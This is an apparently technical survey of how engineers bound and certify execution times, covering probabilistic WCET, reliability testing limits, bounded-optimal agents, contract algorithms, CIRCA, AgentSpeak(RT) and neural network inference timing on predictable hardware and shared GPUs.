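A high-water mark uses only the slowest run, while probabilistic methods also use other runs to estimate how quickly long runs become rare. The result is a probabilistic WCET, or exceedance curve, which gives, for each time budget, an upper bound on the probability that a run exceeds it. Engineers choose an acceptable probability, say one in a billion, and read the corresponding budget off the curve.

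Cazorla, Kosmidis and colleagues (2019) note in *Probabilistic Worst-Case Timing Analysis* that interest in these methods grew because hardware and software became so complex. *PARIS Practical Probabilistic Timing Analysis of Real Time Systems*, a research project at Mälardalen University, also gives an economic reason. If other parts of a system are more likely to fail than the processor is to run out of time, paying for a faster processor to cover a case that almost never happens may be wasteful.

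Davis and Cucu-Grosjean (2019), in *A Survey of Probabilistic Timing Analysis Techniques for Real-Time Systems*, follow the field from its origins in 2000 and divide its methods into static, measurement-based and hybrid ones. Static methods suit hardware that makes random choices, such as a cache that discards items at random. Suppose a program reads memory three times. Each read independently has a 10% chance of missing the cache, and takes 1 cycle on a hit and 100 on a miss. The exceedance curve is then:

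| Budget in cycles | Probability that the run takes longer |
|---|---|
| 3 | 27.1% |
| 102 | 2.8% |
| 201 | 0.1% |
| 300 | 0 |

The curve is correct only if the misses are independent. If the three items always enter and leave the cache together, all three reads miss at once 10% of the time, so the probability of exceeding 201 cycles is 10%, a hundred times the figure in the table.

Measurement-based methods use extreme value theory, which hydrologists also use to estimate the height of a flood that occurs once in a thousand years. Engineers divide their measurements into blocks of equal size and keep the slowest run from each. If the blocks are large and certain conditions hold, the distribution of these maxima is close to one of a single family:

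G(x) = exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

G(x) is the probability that the slowest run in a block takes no longer than x, so 1 − G(x) gives the exceedance curve. μ sets where the distribution lies, σ sets how spread out it is, and ξ sets how quickly its tail thins out. If ξ is negative, no run can exceed a certain maximum. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/σ)), and each tenfold drop in the probability of exceedance adds about the same amount of time. If ξ is positive, each tenfold drop adds more time than the last.

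The shape of the tail matters enormously. Suppose a task runs 100 times a second, each block covers one second, μ is 1,000 microseconds and σ is 10. The table shows the budgets for three tails:

| Probability that a block exceeds the budget | ξ = −0.1 | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,050 µs | 1,069 µs | 1,100 µs |
| 1 in a billion | 1,087 µs | 1,207 µs | 1,694 µs |
| 2.8 in 10 trillion | 1,094 µs | 1,289 µs | 2,701 µs |

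An hour contains 3,600 blocks, so the last row corresponds to one overrun in a billion hours. The three budgets differ by about 5% at a probability that a test of less than an hour can check, but in the last row the highest is almost two and a half times the lowest. An estimate of ξ from 100 blocks could easily be wrong by 0.1.

### Conditions on the curve, and the dispute over them

The usual theory assumes that the measurements are independent and identically distributed. Independence means that one slow run does not make the next more or less likely to be slow. Real tasks often break this condition, because a run starts with the cache as the previous run left it, or because a faulty sensor sends every run down the same slow path until someone repairs the sensor. Identical distribution means that the probabilities stay the same from run to run, which is not true of a program that is slower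 during start-up.

Statistical tests can detect some of these problems, and extended versions of the theory allow limited dependence between runs. But passing a test does not prove that a condition holds, especially in the far tail, where there are no measurements.

Statistical tests on the data cannot show whether the test conditions represented real operation. Suppose an emergency routine takes 5,000 microseconds and real flights trigger it once in a million runs, but the test inputs never do. All three tails in the table would put the probability of such a long run far below one in a billion per hour, because the formula extends the pattern in data that don't include the routine. At 100 runs a second, the long run would actually happen about every 2.8 hours.

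Some researchers proposed changing the hardware to make measurements more representative. In a conventional cache, an item's address determines where it can go. A software update can move two items to addresses that compete for the same place, so a program that ran quickly in testing may run slowly in service. If the cache places items at random, every test run samples a different arrangement, and each arrangement is as likely in testing as in service.

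Reineke argued in *Randomized Caches Considered Harmful in Hard Real-Time Systems* (2014) that conventional caches that discard the least recently used item are better than randomized ones for both static and measurement-based analysis. One difficulty with random placement is that a very slow arrangement may be possible but so rare that tests are likely to miss it. If it occurs once in 100,000 runs, 1,000 tests have a 99% chance of missing it.

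Mezzetti, Ziccardi and colleagues replied in *Randomized Caches Can Be Pretty Useful to Hard Real-Time Systems* (2015) that, with newer methods, the benefits of random caches outweighed the limitations when engineers combined the caches with probabilistic analysis. Engineers can, for example, calculate how likely the bad arrangements are and run more tests accordingly. This answers the objection about rare arrangements, but random caches don't help with inputs that the tests leave out.

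Supporters also argue that a curve with ξ = 0 should err on the side of caution. Its tail never reaches zero, whereas a hard real-time program has a maximum execution time because every loop has a limit. That would be true if the measurements reflected everything that can slow the program down. The emergency routine also has a maximum execution time, but a curve fitted to runs without it contains no information about that maximum.

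A probabilistic WCET is therefore best understood as a conditional estimate. It can be useful for a soft deadline, or where a developer has good reason to believe the tests cover the slow cases. Using it to support a level A claim is harder. DO-178C assigns no failure rate to software at any level, so it gives developers no official probability at which to read the curve, and they would have to justify both their chosen figure and the conditions behind it to the authority.

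### How much failure-free testing can prove

Engineers can avoid extrapolation altogether by counting failures. Suppose a system passes n independent tests without a failure, under conditions like those of real use. If it fails with probability p in each test, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest p that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence, which is about

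p = 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. After 300 tests without a failure, the upper bound is about 1%. The same rule applies to hours of operation if failures occur at a constant rate. After t hours without a failure, the upper bound on the rate is about 3/t per hour.

Aviation authorities commonly expect the probability of a catastrophic failure to be no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years, to support that figure by testing alone. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take 34 years. A single failure would raise the required total to about 4.7 billion hours. Repairing the fault would also create a different program, so the earlier hours might no longer count.

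Counting short runs instead of hours does not improve the bound. A task that runs 100 times a second completes 3.6 billion runs in 10,000 hours. If none is late, the upper bound is about 8 in 10 billion per run. The task runs 360,000 times an hour, so that is 3 in 10,000 per hour, the same bound the engineers would get by counting hours.

Two papers from 1993 made this problem widely known. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, showed that the amount of testing needed to quantify such reliability is prohibitive, then examined two ways of reducing it. One is to track how the failure rate falls as programmers find and fix faults, and extrapolate. They found that this still takes far too much testing to support claims of very low failure rates. The other is to have separate teams each write a version of the program, so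 that the system fails only if several versions fail together.

Suppose two versions of a program each fail on one flight in 100,000. If they fail independently, both fail on only one flight in 10 billion, and engineers only have to test each version enough to confirm the one-in-100,000 rate. But if one failure in 100 affects both versions, they fail together on one flight in 10 million, a thousand times as often. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program through a million tests, and the versions failed on the same inputs more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli argued that experiments can't establish independence at such low rates, because the joint failures they would need to observe are too rare.

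Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a person should believe after a period without failures. Suppose that person starts with no idea of the failure rate and treats all rates as equally likely. After t hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another T hours is

t/(t + T).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of another million is about 0.1%. Someone who wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours must therefore either observe a billion first or start with strong reasons to believe that the system is reliable.

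### What can be added to test evidence

DO-178C also lets developers claim credit for service history as evidence if the earlier use resembles the new one, the configuration is known and operators reported problems reliably. It sets no required number of hours, but Pothon explains that developers who want more credit need more history. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year accumulates 30 million hours in a decade. If no failures occur, this supports an upper bound of one failure per 10 million hours, which is still a hundred times the rate allowed for catastrophic failures.

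A proof can give people reason to believe that a certain kind of failure will never happen, which more hours of testing cannot do. Suppose engineers have a sound timing bound and a scheduling proof, and judge that there is a 99% chance that all the assumptions hold. If the assumptions hold, no deadline is ever missed. If they do not, suppose the engineers' only evidence about the failure rate is that the system has run for 1,000 hours without a miss. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, the chance of a miss in the next 10 hours is then about 1%. The overall chance of a miss in those 10 hours is at most 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000, compared with one in 100 from the tests alone.

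This is a large improvement, but it falls far short of one in a billion per hour. The engineers would need to be almost certain of the proof's assumptions, including the processor model. The 99% is also a judgement that no experiment has measured. Littlewood and Strigini considered proofs, redundant versions, good development practice and experience with similar systems. They concluded that such evidence can strengthen a claim, but none of it was enough to justify the most extreme figures.

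DO-178C avoids the problem by asking for evidence of how developers built and checked the software instead of a measured failure rate. This is practical, but nobody can calculate a program's reliability from its having met 71 objectives. Some researchers would prefer an assurance case, in which developers set out their claims, the evidence and the reasoning that connects them. A report from the research institute SRI argues that assurance cases can fit a particular system more closely than general guidelines, and adapt faster to new techniques. Holloway and Graydon judged assurance cases feasible for airborne software. An assurance case would let a certifier see whether a timing claim depends on a processor model, the choice of tests or an assumption about the tail of a distribution, although each would still need justification.

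## Bounded optimality, or the best program for a given machine

A deadline guarantee shows that a program stays within a limit set in advance. AI theorists have more often asked how well an agent could do at best. Their traditional ideal is an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected value, given what it has observed. No real machine can do this in a complicated world, because working out the best action takes time and the world changes in the meantime.

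Under bounded optimality, the goal is instead to find the best program that a particular machine can run. AI researchers were discussing the idea in the 1980s. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) defined it exactly and proved that some simple agents achieve it.

### Agent functions, programs and machines

An agent function specifies what an agent does at each moment, given everything it has observed so far. It may specify doing nothing, for example while the agent is still thinking. The function only describes behaviour, so a program l has to run on a machine M to produce it. In each time step, the machine carries out a limited number of instructions, updates the program's memory and produces an action, which may be to do nothing.

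Each program therefore produces one agent function on a given machine, but for many agent functions the machine has no program that produces them. Russell and Subramanian call a function feasible if such a program exists:

Feasible(M) = {f : f = Agent(l, M) for some program l that M can run}

Feasibility is a stricter requirement than computability because it requires a program that gives the right output at the right time, not just eventually. A chess program could in principle find the best move by searching every line of play to the end of the game, but in a tournament it would run out of time and lose.

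The designer supplies a utility function U, which scores everything that happens, and a set **E** of possible environments with a probability p(E) for each. The value of a program is its average score:

V(l, M, **E**) = Σ p(E) × U(what happens when l runs on M in E)

A bounded-optimal program has the highest value among all the programs that M can run. At least one exists, because the number of programs is finite. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory has about 67 million bits, so it can hold about 2 to the power of 67 million programs. At least one of them plays the best tournament chess on average, though Russell and Subramanian do not identify which.

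### How this differs from a deadline guarantee

A hard real-time guarantee applies to one program, even if another would do better. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program would do better on the same machine, but it may still be inadequate. Suppose an airbag controller has 16 milliseconds to respond to a crash, and every program that can judge the crash correctly needs at least 20 on its chip. The bounded-optimal program must then either fire the airbag late or guess whether to fire it.

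Bounded optimality and hard deadlines also treat rare cases differently. Suppose program A earns 1 point for each run that finishes on time, but one run in 1,000 is late and loses 10 points. Its average is 0.989. Program B is never late, but its answers are less accurate and earn 0.95. Program A has the higher expected value, but only B meets a hard deadline.

The designer could raise the penalty for lateness. In this example, B becomes the better program once the penalty for a late run exceeds 49 points. If A were late only once in a billion runs, the penalty would have to exceed about 50 million points. The designer could also choose the best program among those proved to meet the deadline. That program would have a hard guarantee, but the guarantee would come from the timing proof.

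The designer also has to supply D. In Russell and Subramanian's framework, a deadline is part of the utility function, and actions taken after it don't affect the score.

### Choosing among procedures with known run times

Searching all possible programs is infeasible, so Russell and Subramanian proved their results for a restricted kind of agent. It faces a series of separate decisions and has a set of decision procedures that each recommend an action. Each procedure has a fixed run time t and a quality q, the average reward for following its recommendation. A program is a list of procedures to run in order. When the deadline arrives or the list ends, the machine takes the action recommended by the finished procedure with the highest q.

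If the agent knows the deadline, the best program runs only the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time (Theorem 1).

An uncertain deadline makes the problem harder. In Russell and Subramanian's example, three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to come at any time from 0 to 10 seconds, and a signal announces it. An agent that runs the first procedure and then the second has no answer for the first 2 seconds, an answer of quality 0.2 from 2 to 7 seconds, and one of quality 0.5 after that. Its expected score is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

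The table compares this with other programs. The last column shows what happens if the second procedure really takes 8 seconds instead of 5.

| Program | Expected score | Score if the second takes 8 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| First alone | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Second alone | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Third alone | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| First, then second | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| First, then third | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Second, then third | 0.25 | 0.10 |

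No program scores more than 0.25 with the stated run times. Theorem 3 gives a general method for finding the best sequence. An agent never needs to run a worse procedure after a better one, so the method considers only sequences of increasing quality. It fills in a table in which S(i, t) is the highest score of any sequence that ends with procedure i at time t:

S(i, t) = max over k < i of [S(k, t − tᵢ) + (qᵢ − qₖ)(1 − P(t))]

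P(t) is the probability that the deadline has arrived by time t, and k = 0 means there is no answer yet. Adding procedure i raises the quality from qₖ to qᵢ, but this helps only if the deadline comes after i has finished. In the example, the first procedure adds 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and the second adds 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, for the same total of 0.25. With 40 procedures that take from 1 to 40 seconds, there are over a trillion sequences of increasing quality, but filling in the table takes only about a million steps.

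The proof of optimality depends on correct run times. If the second procedure takes 8 seconds, the supposedly optimal sequence scores 0.16, while the third procedure alone scores 0.21. The third is the better choice whenever the second takes more than about 6.3 seconds. A wrong run time can do more harm when the deadline is fixed. With a deadline of 6 seconds, the optimal choice under Theorem 1 is the second procedure, and if that takes 8 seconds, the agent has no answer by the deadline.

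Engineers could use sound worst-case execution time bounds in these calculations. Each procedure would then finish no later than assumed, so the program's true average score could not be lower than the calculated one. But the program they choose might not be optimal. If the third procedure has a bound of 7 seconds but always takes 4, running it alone scores 0.42, yet engineers using the bound would still choose a program with a calculated score of 0.25.

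### A simulated mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian tried their method on a simulated machine that reads the zip code on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. If the machine has no good answer when the next letter arrives, it rejects the current one. They assumed that a neural network that runs for time t reads a proportion 1 − e^(−0.9t) of the codes correctly. The fastest network therefore reads 59% correctly, and one that takes five times as long reads 99%.

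The method had 40 networks to choose from. The best sequence and the best single network both scored highest at six letters a minute, where the sequence scored about 7% higher on the same hardware. The sequence rejected fewer letters because a fast network gave an early answer that slower ones could improve if there was time. Its advantage was larger when the gaps between letters varied more.

These were simulations with an assumed accuracy curve and a known run time for each network. The machine could also drop a network at any moment and immediately act on the best answer so far, so letters never jammed. On real hardware, someone would have to prove a bound on the time between the warning signal and the action. This is an ordinary hard real-time problem, but a much smaller one than bounding a network's run time.

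### When the procedures are learned

Theorem 7 covers procedures learned from examples. Suppose that for each run time, training finds a procedure whose quality is within ε of the best possible, except with probability δ. Tests then estimate its quality to within ε_q, except with probability δ_q. If the best program contains m procedures, the program built from the learned ones satisfies

V(best) − V(learned) ≤ ε + 2ε_q

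with probability greater than 1 − m(δ + δ_q).

For example, if ε is 0.02, ε_q is 0.01, m is 5, and δ and δ_q are each 0.001, the learned program's average score is within 0.04 of the best with a probability above 99%. If scores lie between 0 and 1, about 38,000 test episodes are enough to estimate one procedure's quality to within 0.01 with 99.9% probability, according to a standard statistical bound.

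This result limits only the average loss, so a shortfall of 0.04 could mean slightly worse answers in every episode or complete failure in 4% of them. The theorem also requires the training episodes to resemble later use, and Russell and Subramanian point out that an agent's own learning may change the situations it meets.

The theorem takes run times as given, since the training produces one procedure for each permitted run time. Russell and Subramanian left learning the run times and deadline distributions for future work, but they expected to derive similar error limits when the agent also estimates these from examples. Such limits would hold only with some probability, so they could not replace a sound bound. Applying the optimality proof to an agent built around a language model would require run times for the model and everything else the agent calls.

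### Programs that can be interrupted

The mail sorter can stop at any time and use its best answer so far. Some algorithms naturally work this way, such as one that starts with a rough delivery route and keeps making small improvements. Researchers call these algorithms interruptible. A contract algorithm has to be told its time limit at the start and may have no useful answer before that limit. An example is a search that sets its depth to fit the time available. *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* (Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues, 2002) notes that contract algorithms are often easier to design and maintain.

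*Composing Real-Time Systems* (Russell and Zilberstein, 1991) showed how to turn a contract algorithm into an interruptible one. The machine runs the contract algorithm with a time limit of 1 second, then 2, 4, 8 and so on. When interrupted, it returns the answer from the longest completed run. The worst moment for an interruption is just before a run finishes, because the time spent on that run is wasted.

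| Current run (seconds) | Ends at (seconds) | Longest completed run before then | Total time ÷ longest completed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 15 | 4 | 3.75 |
| 16 | 31 | 8 | 3.875 |

The ratio in the last column approaches 4 but never reaches it. An agent that knew the available time in advance could spend all of it on one run. Without that knowledge, the agent needs a machine up to four times as fast to do equally well. *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (2020) describes this ratio as a trade-off between processor speed and resilience to interruptions.

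Doubling the length of each run gives the lowest ratio. If each run is b times as long as the last, the ratio approaches b²/(b − 1), which is 4 when b is 2 and 4.5 when b is 1.5 or 3. Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing (1999) proved in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* that no schedule on a single processor can achieve a ratio below 4. According to *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025), doubling schedules are essentially the only ones that achieve 4.

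More processors reduce the penalty. Bernstein and colleagues proved that the best possible ratio with m processors is

(m + 1)^((m + 1)/m) / m.

This is about 2.6 for two processors, 1.9 for four and 1.5 for eight. The calculation assumes that runs on different processors don't slow one another down, which is often untrue of cores that share memory.

### Optimal up to a constant factor

Even a small change in a machine's speed can change which program is best. Russell and Subramanian therefore defined a looser property, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program l has it if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every other program l′ and every level of complexity n above n₀,

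V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n).

Here V* is the lowest value a program gets in any environment of complexity n, and kM is the same machine made k times as fast. The program on the faster machine must do at least as well as any other program on the original machine. Complexity theorists make a similar allowance when they call a sorting method efficient without stating how many seconds it takes.

Russell and Subramanian used the doubling schedule to build a "universal" program that has this property whatever form the time pressure takes. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2, 4, 8 and so on. None of the three procedures from the earlier example fits in 1 second, the first is best for 2 and 4, and the third is best for 8, so the universal program runs the first procedure twice and then the third.

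On the original machine, the third procedure finishes after 11 seconds, past the deadline. The universal program scores 0.16, compared with 0.25 for the best program. On a machine four times as fast, the third procedure finishes after 2.75 seconds and the universal program scores about 0.55, so the extra speed more than makes up for the lack of information about the deadline distribution.

This is useful for comparing designs, but it cannot certify a hard deadline. Suppose the best program for an airbag's chip decides within 10 milliseconds, and the deadline is 16 milliseconds. A universal program may need up to 40 milliseconds on the same chip, so it could miss the deadline and still be optimal up to a factor of four. The general definition allows any constant k. It also requires nothing in environments with a complexity below n₀, and these may include every environment the system will meet.

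A faster chip would solve the problem only if someone knew k and could prove that at least one program meets the deadline on the slower machine. The definition also assumes that the new machine carries out every step k times as fast, but a processor with a faster clock may still wait just as long for main memory. Bounding the universal program's running time directly may be simpler than meeting these conditions.

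### Predicting the deadline

Later researchers asked how much an agent gains if it can predict when the interruption will come. If the prediction is 100 seconds, the agent can arrange its doubling schedule so that a 50-second run ends exactly then, which reduces the ratio from 4 to 2 if the prediction is correct. If the interruption comes a fraction of a second early, the longest completed run is only 25 seconds, and the ratio rises to almost 4.

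Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice*, proved that any schedule with a ratio of 2 for a correct prediction and at most 4 otherwise has this weakness. They also found schedules that use a probability distribution over interruption times instead of a single predicted time. If the distribution is right, the ratio of the expected interruption time to the expected length of the longest completed run is at most about 2.77. The ratio for any single interruption never exceeds 4, even if the distribution is wrong. For the distributions hardest to plan for, performance declined gradually as the predicted distribution became less accurate. *Learning-Augmented Online Bidding in Stochastic Settings* (2025) extends the method to predictions that improve while the program runs.

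In *Allocating Planning Effort when Actions Expire*, Shperberg, Coles and colleagues (2019) considered an agent whose options disappear while it thinks. For example, a plan to catch a bus is useless if the agent finishes it after the bus has left. If two plans each need five more minutes of work and both expire in six, the agent should finish one of them instead of dividing its time and losing both. Shperberg and colleagues looked for the division of planning time most likely to produce at least one plan in time.

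Shperberg and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-hard even when the deadlines are known, so there is probably no fast method that always finds the best answer. A fast method does exist when the deadlines are known and extra time on a plan brings steadily smaller gains. Deciding how to divide its time also takes the agent time. Shperberg and colleagues therefore recommend quick approximations, which may work well in practice but don't guarantee that a plan will be ready.

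The idea of making the best use of limited computing power has also spread from AI to cognitive science, where *Resource-rational analysis* uses it to reconcile people's impressive mental skills with their apparent irrationality.

### CIRCA, which keeps the planner outside the guarantee

Musliner and colleagues built CIRCA, the system that controls their simulated robot arm, from two subsystems on separate processors. One contains the planner, which has no time limit. The other only carries out a fixed, repeating schedule of simple reactions. A scheduler between them checks whether the reactions the planner chooses fit in the available time.

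Each reaction has a test and an action, both with worst-case times, and a maximum interval between tests. If a rectangular part becomes ready just after a test begins, the robot may not detect it until the next test, up to 11.2 seconds later. That test and the action then take up to 2.7 seconds, so the longest possible delay is 13.9 seconds.

To show that a plan is safe, CIRCA maps the situations the robot could be in and how unexpected events, processes that take time, and the robot's own actions could change one situation into another. If an action's longest delay is shorter than the minimum time a dangerous process needs to cause harm, CIRCA removes that danger from the map. It then removes every situation the robot can no longer reach, and the plan is safe if failure is one of the situations removed.

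For example, the robot has 30 seconds to press a button after a warning light comes on. It may first have to stop moving and put down a part. If stopping can take up to 4 seconds and putting down the part up to 12, the robot must be guaranteed to press the button within the remaining 14.

CIRCA uses a description of the robot's surroundings to work out how often each reaction must run, which automates part of the physical claim in a real-time guarantee. People still have to write that description, and Musliner and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees are only as good as the description. If it leaves out a possible event, the robot may have no reaction to that event.

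The guarantee also requires the sensors and actions to work every time. A correct reading may not be enough if the situation can change before the action takes effect. Musliner and colleagues give the example of a system that checks that a building is empty and then demolishes it. Someone could walk in just after the check. Sensors placed several metres from the building would show that nobody is close enough to reach it within the next few seconds.

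The current schedule must be able to keep the agent safe for as long as planning takes. The robot arm can put unfamiliar parts on its table, and a mobile robot can stop. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so it would have to wait some other way, such as by circling, which it could do only until its fuel ran low. CIRCA switches to a new plan only from a situation that the new plan can also handle.

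CIRCA guarantees that the robot will avoid the failures represented in its model. It does not guarantee that the planner will find a way to pack a new shape, or that the packing will be efficient. Useful but nonessential reactions run in the remaining time. If the essential reactions do not fit in the time available, CIRCA can report this before the robot starts work, and may then look for an easier plan, such as one with a slower conveyor belt.

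### AgentSpeak(RT), which promises deadlines with a chosen probability

*Agent programming with priorities and deadlines* (Vikhorev, Alechina and Logan, 2011) extends AgentSpeak(L), a language in which a programmer writes down an agent's beliefs, its goals and its plans for responding to events. In the extended language, AgentSpeak(RT), each event can have a deadline and a priority. The programmer chooses a probability α with which the agent's plans should finish on time.

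Each plan has a profile of how likely it is to succeed within a given time. The agent uses this profile to look up how much time the plan needs to succeed with probability α. It then goes through the plans from highest to lowest priority and accepts each one if it and the plans already accepted can all meet their deadlines. It runs the accepted plans in order of deadline.

In one example, a trading agent with α = 0.9 starts work at time 1,000 on a low-priority bid that needs 50 units of time and is due by 1,060. At 1,030, a client asks it to make a more important bid that needs 20 units and is due by 1,065. The first bid still needs 20 units, so the agent cannot finish both in time. It drops the first and loses the 30 units of work already done.

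Vikhorev and colleagues proved that the time between an event and the agent's decision about it is at most two cycles of the program that runs the agent. This requires limits on the number of beliefs and goals, how far ahead deadlines can be, how short plans can be and how long each action can take. The decision may be to ignore the event, so the result does not guarantee that the agent will act on it.

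Vikhorev and colleagues also proved that an accepted plan finishes on time with probability α as long as nothing changes the schedule. This result follows directly from the profiles, so if simulations produced a profile that is too optimistic, the true probability will be lower than α. They also assume that a plan's expected time does not depend on which other plans the agent is carrying out.

When α is 1, the agent accepts only plans that are certain to finish in time, which they call hard real-time behaviour. The programmer would then need a guaranteed maximum time for every action. For sending a bid, that maximum would have to include time spent on the network and at the auction site as well as on the agent's own processor.

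In a changing environment, the agent may have no room for a plan or may drop it later for something more important. Vikhorev and colleagues estimate the probability of completing a plan by multiplying the probability that there is room for it, the probability that nothing displaces it, and α. If these are 95%, 90% and 90%, the agent completes the plan about 77% of the time. To raise this figure, the developer has to shorten the plans or make higher-priority events less frequent.

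## How long learned components take to run

A timing bound depends on a program's loops, branches and memory accesses. Training changes none of these in a feedforward network, the simplest kind of neural network. Numbers go through the network's layers once, from first to last, and each layer multiplies its inputs by stored weights and adds up the results. The designer fixes the number and size of the layers beforehand, and training only sets the weights.

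### Networks that do the same work for every input

A layer with 200 inputs and 100 outputs carries out 20,000 multiplications, whatever the image shows. Its code consists of loops with fixed limits and hardly any branches, so its running time is easier to bound than that of much ordinary software. The seL4 analysis needed hand-written loop limits and a search for impossible paths, whereas a code generator for a feedforward network can take every loop limit from the description of the layers, and the resulting code has essentially one path.

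*ACETONE*, a 2022 paper, presents such a generator. It turns a trained feedforward network into equivalent C code, and the analysis tool OTAWA can then bound the code's running time. The C code also has to give the same answers as the original network. *Automatic predictable C code generation of machine learning models for avionics systems*, a set of slides on the same problem, lists differences of at most 0.00000006 between the two sets of answers for four small networks. The bounds on these networks' running times ranged from 91 million to 109 billion cycles.

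The generator originally produced code for a single core. Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues extended it to several cores in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (2026), partly because they consider the aviation industry not yet ready to use dedicated AI chips in flight. Their main example is an image-recognition network whose execution time is bounded at 29 billion cycles on one core, or 29 seconds at a billion cycles per second. Spreading the layers over four cores lowered the bound by only 8%, because two layers that ran one after the other accounted for 24 billion of those cycles. On a real four-core chip, the measured time also fell by 8%.

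These measurements cannot confirm the bounds, because OTAWA had no model of the measured chip, so Aït-Aïssa and colleagues computed the bounds for a different processor. They did not study interference between cores and assumed that a safety margin would cover it. On the real chip, the cores slowed one another heavily while reading the input, and one layer took far longer than usual in one run out of ten. The network's regular structure makes the longest path easy to find, but engineers still need a correct model of the processor.

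Arithmetic can also make a deadline hard to guarantee. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) describes a controller for a small-scale racing car that had to produce an output every 100 milliseconds. Even on the predictable processor Patmos, the analysis could guarantee the deadline only with a special arithmetic library, because the running time of floating-point calculations was hard to predict.

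A network's timing bound can still hold after retraining if the arithmetic takes the same time for all values. If the new weights are stored in the same places in memory, the number of operations and the addresses don't change. Developers who retrained such a network every month could keep their timing evidence, but they would need new evidence that its answers were right.

### Predictable chips for neural networks

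Neural networks need more arithmetic and memory than most predictable processors offer. *MultiVic* (Kirschner, Dudzik and colleagues, 2025) describes a predictable processor that aims to provide enough of both. Each worker core has a scratchpad memory that no other worker can use. A separate management core moves data between the scratchpads and main memory on a timetable fixed before the program runs. The workers therefore cannot delay one another, and they are free of timing anomalies, so engineers can safely combine the worst cases of the parts into a bound for the whole. Main memory access times still vary, so the timetable has to allow for the slowest.

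Kirschner and colleagues tested versions with 2 to 16 workers by multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices 100 times on each. Such multiplications make up most of the work in many networks. The running times varied very little, though the variation grew with the number of workers because smaller pieces of work required more trips to main memory. The eight-worker version was the fastest, at 4.33 seconds if run at its top clock speed. With 16 workers, the job took fewer cycles, but the wiring became so congested that the clock had to run more slowly.

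The prototype performed about 250 million multiplications per second, which is slow for this kind of work, although it ran on a reprogrammable chip. Kirschner and colleagues had not yet built a compiler for whole networks. Low variation over 100 runs also does not establish a bound on the worst-case execution time. The fixed timetable rules out networks whose data movements depend on the input.

Some commercial chips use a similar approach. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) describes a Groq processor that has no caches and follows a schedule fixed in advance, so every run takes the same number of cycles. The first version could store 230 megabytes, so a language model with 70 billion one-byte weights would need about 300 of these chips.

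### What inference libraries do behind the scenes

Most developers run their networks with a general-purpose inference library instead of generating special C code. *ANIRA* (Ackva and Schulz, 2025) tests three popular libraries for use in music software, which must deliver each block of sound before the previous one finishes playing. At 48,000 samples per second, a block of 256 samples lasts 5.3 milliseconds.

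They used a tool that detects operations with no dependable time limit, such as requesting memory or waiting for a lock. They ran several networks 50 times in a row, and all three libraries performed such operations in every run. All three requested memory, and LibTorch also used locks. During its first run of one network, LibTorch also opened files and paused its own execution, and its first nine runs of that network were significantly slower than its average. The networks had between about 2,000 and 30,000 weights, tiny by current standards, so their size was not the cause.

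Such an operation does not necessarily make a result late. But Ackva and Schulz say that as long as the libraries contain such operations, developers can only estimate the longest running time through extensive benchmarks. An earlier study had found the same libraries safe after their first run. Ackva and Schulz suggest that it missed the problem because it used simpler networks and a different detection method.

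Their own library, anira, runs the network separately, so the part of the program that delivers the sound never waits for it. This delays the sound by at least the length of the longest measured run, rounded up to whole blocks. If that run took 7 milliseconds, the sound would come out two blocks, or 10.7 milliseconds, late. If a later run took 12 milliseconds, the listener could hear a gap. The design keeps the network's delays from holding up other code, but the network's running time still has no bound.

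### Sharing a graphics processor

Large networks usually run on graphics processors, or GPUs, which carry out thousands of calculations at once. In *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026) tested whether two networks can share a GPU without delaying each other. They found the highest rate at which each network, running alone, completed several batches of 1,000 runs without a late result. They then kept one network at that rate, ran a second beside it at increasing rates, and counted how often the first was late.

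NVIDIA's strongest separation method, MIG, divides both the computing units and the memory of its larger GPUs. It kept late results close to zero for medium-sized networks, but large ones started to run late when their neighbours ran fast. MIG also slowed one network from 95 runs per second on the whole GPU to 76 on the largest share that left room for another of the same size.

Small boards of the kind used in robots lack MIG, so Martín and colleagues tried Green Contexts, which divide the computing units but not the memory. On the smallest board, the Jetson Orin Nano, this worked badly because two networks running together drew about 20 watts, the most the board allows, and the board cut the GPU's clock speed to nearly half. On a larger board with a 50-watt limit, set to the same clock speed, Green Contexts separated the networks almost as well as MIG. The larger board also has faster memory,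 which may explain part of the improvement. Still, programs that share no computing units can slow each other down through the power supply, and an engineer listing a chip's interference channels could easily overlook this one.

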